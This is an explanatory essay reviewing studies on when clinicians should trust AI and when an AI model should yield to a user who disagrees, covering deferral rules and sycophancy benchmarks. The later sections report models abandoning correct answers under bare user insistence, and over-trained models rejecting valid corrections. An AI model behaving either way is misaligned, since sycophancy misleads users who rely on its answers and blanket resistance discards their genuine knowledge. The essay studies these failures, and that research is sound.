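In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn in this way. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were wrong, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

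The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterward they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians' average rating was 69.5 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The physicians' decisions had made the error harder to detect. On average, they gave the drug to all but about three of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive, which left too few untreated patients to show how many would have recovered without it. Their average rating for this group, 69.5, was almost the same as the 70% recovery rate with the drug, as if they had credited the drug with every recovery. They left about 13 of the other 30 patients untreated, and their rating for that group was nearly correct.

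Still, the physicians had enough evidence to question the labels. A typical physician treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other, and the treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups. A physician who compared the two rates would have had little reason to think the drug worked better for the first group.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient. The physicians generally trusted the labels again and did not realize the drug was useless. This failure is more serious because a physician who believes in a useless drug may keep prescribing it and credit it with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

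The physicians' opinions of AI don't seem to explain the first experiment's results. Neither a favorable attitude toward AI nor a belief that this AI was reliable significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found a similar pattern when members of the public saw wrong labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI. People may therefore be slow to question any official label.

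The experiments probably understate how well doctors learn. Vinas and colleagues gave participants no medical details about the patients, so they could not use what they knew about how diseases and drugs work. Only the label distinguished one patient from another. In practice, a doctor who saw a patient labelled insensitive recover could examine her and look for a reason.

A study of radiologists at work shows that people change how they respond to an AI over several years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists as a large hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but this fell to 12% by the second year and then leveled off.

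The radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less willing to question it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Patients benefited if the rejections the radiologists stopped making had been mistakes, but the hospital lost useful information if some had rested on something the radiologist knew about the patient.

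Radiologists who reject the AI's findings equally often may do so for different reasons. The hospital's software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts to inspect them. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI on 91% of the clots it flagged. Agreement was 81% among those who inspected only 8% of the alerts, and also among those who inspected 45%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts were bypassing the AI, while those who inspected the most were checking it closely.

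To find out which rejections were justified, the hospital would need to know whether the patients had clots. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and doctors presumably ordered those scans for patients who worried them. Even a repeat scan may not settle the question. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, neither the radiologists nor the AI found a clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

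## Whether a model can tell when its user knows more

Radiologists working with an AI have to judge when its findings are wrong. An AI assistant faces the reverse problem when its user disagrees with it, because the user may be mistaken or may know something the assistant was never told. If the assistant could tell which, it could defer to the user only in the second case.

### A rule for yielding

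Suppose a nurse and a model disagree about whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. The question has a yes-or-no answer, so exactly one of them is right. Let *q* be the chance that the nurse disagrees because she has relevant private information. Suppose that in such disagreements she is right 90% of the time when she has private information and 20% of the time when she doesn't. These numbers are an illustration and don't come from any study. Then

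chance that the nurse is right = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the model should switch to her answer when this chance is above 50%, which happens when q is above 0.43.

The 20% is reasonable because a person who is less accurate than the model is usually wrong when they disagree. If a nurse without private information judges 60% of patients correctly, the model judges 86% correctly, and their errors are unrelated, she will be right in only about a fifth of the cases where they disagree.

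When one mistake is worse than the other, the model should yield if

0.2 + 0.7q > cost of wrongly yielding / (cost of wrongly yielding + cost of wrongly standing firm)

Suppose the nurse wants a home visit that the model recommends against, and failing to visit a patient who returns is three times as bad as wasting a visit. The model should yield if she has more than a 25% chance of being right, so q need only be above 0.07. If she instead wants to cancel a visit that the model recommends, yielding risks the worse error, so she needs more than a 75% chance of being right, and q must be above 0.79. If a wrongly canceled visit were more than nine times as bad as a wasted one, the model should keep its recommendation even if she certainly has private information, because she would still be wrong 10% of the time.

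The model can also ask the nurse whether she knows something that isn't in the records. At q = 0.4 she has a 48% chance of being right, so a model that can't ask should stand firm, and it will be wrong 48% of the time. If her reply reveals whether she has such information, the model can yield when she does and stand firm when she doesn't. It will be wrong in 10% of the first cases and 20% of the second, so its overall error rate falls to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

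| q | Best choice without asking | Error rate without asking | Error rate after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Stand firm | 23.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | Stand firm | 34% | 18% |
| 0.4 | Stand firm | 48% | 16% |
| 0.6 | Yield | 38% | 14% |
| 0.9 | Yield | 17% | 11% |

The question is most useful near the threshold, where the model is least able to predict who is right. At q = 0.05, asking it prevents only 4 errors in 100 disagreements, which may not justify interrupting a busy nurse each time.

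These gains also depend on accurate replies. If half of the nurses without private information claimed to have some, asking at q = 0.4 would cut the error rate only to 34%.

### Learning from past disagreements

To use this rule, a model needs an estimate of q, or at least of how often its user is right when the two disagree. A hospital could get the second figure from its records. A related method, learning to defer, trains a model either to answer a case or to pass it to a person.

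Older methods had a model pass on the cases it was unsure about. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed that it should also take account of how well the person would do, since handing over a hard case doesn't help if the person is even more likely to get it wrong. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train a single model that can choose "defer" as well as any of the possible answers. With enough data, their method approaches the best rule, which is to pass a case on when

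P(person is right, given the model's inputs) > P(model is right, given the model's inputs)

The training data must include what the model saw, what the person decided and what happened. Such records are hard to get when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, and none exist yet for a nurse who started last week.

Learning to defer, like any method that allocates cases using only the model's inputs, can't account for a fact the model was never given. It can learn that nurses usually know more about elderly patients who live at home, and pass those patients on to them, but it can't detect that a nurse has just discovered that one of these patients has nobody to fetch her medicine. In effect, it estimates an average q for each kind of case.

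Campagner and colleagues summarize several later extensions of the method. Some systems offer the person a short list of possible answers to choose from. Other researchers proved that finding the best division of cases between person and model is computationally infeasible in general, so practical systems may have to use approximations. Campagner and colleagues also point out that under deferral either the person or the model makes the final judgment alone, so the method doesn't combine the person's information with the model's.

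A model given the person's answer first has more information to work with. Campagner and colleagues collected seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their counts can be used to calculate how often the clinician was right when the two disagreed.

| Task | Disagreements | Clinician's first answer was right | Clinician was right when she kept her answer |
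|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 507 | 44% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 256 | 32% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 97 | 52% | 83% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 1,510 | 32% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 931 | 43% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 1,154 | 55% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 2,572 | 58% | 79% |

The yielding rule uses the figure in the third column, which ranges from 32% to 58%. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, an AI should have yielded to the clinicians on some tasks and kept its own answer on others.

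The last column shows how much an AI could learn from a clinician keeping her answer after seeing the AI's. For colorectal lesions, clinicians who kept their answer were right 79% of the time, while clinicians were right in 58% of all disagreements. For knee scans, keeping an answer was almost no indication of whether it was right. An assistant therefore can't give this signal the same weight everywhere, but it could learn the right weight for a particular group of users.

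Researchers simulated the AI's answers in five of the seven studies, and a real AI's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The clinicians also worked from scans, tracings and video clips, so the results mostly reflect skill at reading them. Clinicians who had met the patients might have been right more often.

### Why confidence is a poor substitute for records

Without records, a model might defer to its user when the user is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that this policy has no guarantee, even if both parties' probabilities are accurate on average.

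Suppose a nurse gives 100 patients a 90% risk of returning, and 90 of them do. The model gives ten of these 100 patients a risk of only 20%. The nurse is wrong in all ten disagreements if these are the patients who don't return, and right in all ten if they are among the 90 who do. The model's 20% can be accurate on average either way. If it gives that figure to 50 patients in all, the figure is accurate when ten of them return, and those ten can be the disputed patients or ten of the other 40.

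The nurse and the model would report the same probabilities in both situations, so no rule based on those reports can tell the situations apart. The theorem's exception for complete certainty is little help to a chatbot, because no record shows that a user who types "I'm 100% sure" is right every time she says so.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, who proved the theorem, write that predictions can be combined successfully when the parties' errors are independent, or when there are records showing how their predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. They add that designers can't generally ensure that a person and an algorithm make independent estimates, so records are the more practical basis.

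Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who knows how accurate she is and how closely her predictions and an AI's move together. She doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions track the truth, because finding out would require outcomes she doesn't have. She wants a way of using the AI that never does worse, on average, than ignoring it.

They prove that she can find one if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go in the opposite direction. She starts with her own prediction, works out what she would have expected the AI to predict, and moves a little toward the AI by an amount that depends on the surprise. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, this is safe only when

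covariance of the two errors < minimum covariance of the AI's prediction with the truth × share of the variance in her own predictions that is error

When the shared error is large, an unexpectedly high figure from the AI may mainly mean that her own figure is also too high. She might then do best to lower her estimate, but without outcomes she can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. They also tried prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's. Only one combination of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation, a prompt for contrarian reasoning used on the social science experiments. Combining those forecasts with people's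 reduced squared error by about 6%.

Their decision-maker is a person, but the same mathematics applies to an assistant that has a measure of its own accuracy but not of its user's. The assistant can use the user's answer more safely if the user's errors have different causes from its own. A nurse who has visited a patient's home probably makes different mistakes from a model that uses the hospital's records, while a user who read the same websites the model was trained on may well make the same mistakes as the model.

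### When the user has different aims

A user with excellent private information may still use it for a purpose the organization doesn't share. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) works out when an organization should itself act on an algorithm's prediction and when it should leave the decision to an informed employee.

Suppose a hospital wants a home visit whenever a patient's risk of readmission is above 30%, but a nurse finds visits burdensome and makes them only above 50%. The model estimates one patient's risk at 20%. If the nurse's private information will change this estimate to either 60% or 10%, the hospital should let her decide, because both would want a visit at 60% and neither would at 10%. If her information could raise the estimate to at most 40%, she would never visit, so the hospital would gain nothing by letting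 her decide.

Xu proves that delegation is strictly better only in the first kind of case, where the employee's information can lead to two different decisions and the organization would agree with her on both. Her two possible estimates must therefore be further apart than the two decision thresholds. Here the estimates differ by 50 percentage points and the thresholds by 20.

Giving the employee better information can make delegation worse. For example, the nurse would visit a patient with a 55% risk if she knew nothing more. But she may have a weak clue that is equally likely to raise her estimate to 65% or lower it to 45%. She will then skip the patients at 45%, although the hospital wants them visited. Her decisions are worse by the hospital's standards even though the clue improved her predictions. Xu also shows that requiring a human in every decision can lead to worse results for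 some cases than leaving people out.

The theory assumes that the organization knows the employee's aims and how good her information is, but a public chatbot usually has neither piece of information about its user. Conflicting aims are mostly not a problem when a user is deciding about her own life, because the threshold that matters is hers.

### Objections with and without new facts

A chatbot usually has no record of how often a user is right, so it has to judge from what she writes. Her objection may contain a new fact or only insistence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open-weight models responded to each kind of objection.

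When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers said they thought a particular wrong answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. In a further test, they presented the same note as something the user thought.

| Model | Right answers abandoned after insistence | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Wrong answers corrected when the note was the user's claim |
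|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers for no reason more often than they corrected wrong ones for good reason. Qwen was much better at telling when a change was justified. All four models gave less weight to a note when it came as the user's own claim, which is reasonable if users are less reliable than reference works.

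The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used bare insistence only on right answers and notes only on wrong ones. A model that often changed its answer, whatever the reason, would score high on both measures. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged both right and wrong answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

One of the models Lee tested, Qwen3 4B, initially got 66% of its answers right. When it had room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens (a few sentences), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy didn't improve.

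Lee derives a break-even rule for such challenges. If a model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, a challenge improves its accuracy only when

accuracy before the challenge < c / (c + k)

The break-even point for Qwen3 4B was 76%. As a model becomes more accurate, it has more right answers that a challenge could overturn and fewer wrong ones that a challenge could fix, so if c and k stay the same, challenges eventually do more harm than good.

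Lee's challenge followed every answer, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. The improvement came from the model checking its own work. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may likewise be rechecking its work rather than deferring to the user.

Larger models differ in the same way. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed conversations with eleven commercial models, with and without a line of pushback, and attributed only the difference to the pushback. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out fresh calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% with most kinds of polite pushback. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with fresh calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often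 than wrong ones.

Models also respond differently to different kinds of unsupported objection. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Among ten of the models, those that changed their verdicts most under one kind of objection were no more likely to change them under the other, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

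Sonnet's remedy of recalculating works for arithmetic because the problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a model can't learn whether a patient has someone at home by recalculating.

### Models that resist users who are right

A developer can make a model less sycophantic by making it harder to persuade, but then it may also reject good corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured both effects in recent commercial models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source they described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was right on half of the questions and wrong on the rest.

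Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Opus's lower overall rate makes it look far less sycophantic, but it resisted suggestions regardless of their source and rejected many corrections it should have accepted.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models in various ways not to defer to users. The models adopted fewer suggestions from users, but also fewer from the trustworthy sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 among the commercial models).

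Sycophancy and accepting correction from a reliable source seem to depend on some of the same internal weights. In two small open models, the researchers used examples of sycophancy to find the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to it, and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes when a reliable source pointed them out. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same.

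Training a model to resist users who are wrong can also make it less likely to accept correct evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers when a user insisted on wrong ones. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing a reference note also fell, by 54 points. They then trained all four models to resist insistence and accept evidence at the same time, but at least one of the two abilities did not improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

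*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested whether older models would accept a right answer that a user offered tentatively. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted it only 27% to 47% of the time. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted it 65% to 80% of the time and still resisted wrong suggestions well. The conflict between resisting pressure and accepting corrections may therefore result partly from crude training.

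### Why sycophancy can look like justified yielding

Suppose a nurse tells an assistant that a patient will certainly return to hospital because she has nobody at home, and the assistant raises its estimate of the risk. The assistant may have used the new fact or responded to the nurse's certainty, and the conversation would look the same either way. Knowing that the patient did return wouldn't show which happened, because an assistant that simply agrees with its user is also right whenever the user is right.

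Counting changed answers can't distinguish sycophancy from justified revision. *FIGS* (2026) describes 55 conversations in which a user brought valid new evidence and the assistant should have revised its position. An existing sycophancy test based on changes of side flagged 25 of them. The paper's own scoring method, designed to allow for justified changes, cleared 14 of those 25.

Experimenters can learn more by changing only one part of the message. If the nurse sounds just as sure but gives no reason, and the assistant still raises its estimate by the same amount, it is responding to her confidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, turn this idea into two requirements. A model's answer should stay the same when a user adds pressure without evidence, and it should change when the evidence is reversed. The second requirement rules out a model that never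 changes its answer, which would meet the first.

It is hard to tell pressure from evidence, because even an opinion given without a reason can be evidence if it comes from someone who is usually right. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by comparing how a model responds to the user's opinion with how it responds to the same opinion from a named third person. If the model shifts further toward the opinion when it comes from the user, the opinion itself can't explain the difference.

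For GPT-4o mini, the third person's opinion had the same average effect as raising a probability from 50% to 58%, and the user's opinion was equivalent to raising it from 50% to 60%. Most of the model's apparent deference to the user was therefore a response to hearing any opinion. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the third person's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's was equivalent to a rise from 50% to 76%.

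Even this comparison has a weakness, since a user may know more than a stranger about the subject. A nurse's opinion about her own patient should count for more than that of someone the assistant knows only by name. Atwell and colleagues' tasks, such as predicting how a conversation between other people would end, gave the user no such advantage.

Sycophancy can also improve a model's answers by accident. Atwell and colleagues found that when a model had reacted too little to evidence, deferring to a user who favored the conclusion the evidence supported usually brought it closer to the answer Bayes' rule would give. In these cases, someone who judged only the model's final answers would reward it for agreeing with the user.

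Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence. When told that only a private grader would see their answers, models followed users' wrong suggestions about as often as when the user would see them, so a desire to please may not be the main cause of sycophancy. If so, sycophancy and justified yielding differ mainly in whether the claim deserved the weight the model gave it.

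### What an unverifiable claim should count for

Most of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Private information is harder to assess because the assistant usually can't check it. For example, when a user says that a patient has nobody at home, the assistant's only evidence is the user's statement.

When a nurse says that a patient has nobody at home, the model should first consider how likely she would be to say so if it weren't true. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 patients with a 20% risk have nobody at home. Those 20 have a 60% risk, and the other 80 have a 10% risk. Suppose nurses make this report for 95% of the patients who have nobody at home and 5% of those who have somebody. A report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19, which raises its probability from 20% to 83%. The patient's risk rises to 51%, well above the 30%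 threshold for a visit.

Now suppose the same words come from callers who want a free visit and would say them in half of the cases where they are false. Hearing the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.9, which gives it a 32% chance of being true. The patient's risk rises to 26%, too low for a visit. Neither ignoring unverifiable claims nor accepting them all would give the right decision for both groups.

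Claimed expertise raises the same problem. Mohsin and colleagues classify a doctor's explanation of how the body processes a drug as evidence, and the words "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. This distinction makes sense for training because anyone can type that they are a doctor. But a real doctor's opinion about a drug is more likely to be right than a random user's, so an ideal reasoner would give the claim some weight unless impostors were very common. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a claim of expertise should get, and say it depends on the stakes and the system's intended role.

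Current models don't seem to give users' claims a sensible weight. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), models that process both text and images gave in 58% of the time on average after a single bare statement of a wrong answer, and 45% of the time after an appeal to authority. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. This is the right direction, but in an ordinary conversation the user could invent the record too.

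An organization can give a model information about the user that the conversation lacks. A hospital's software can confirm that the user is a nurse on the patient's ward, and its records may show how often nurses' reports of this kind have proved correct. A public chatbot can ask how the user knows. Someone who has visited the patient can say when she went and who answered the door, and a person who is only guessing may admit it. A liar can invent these details, so the answers are weaker evidence when the user would gain from a false claim.
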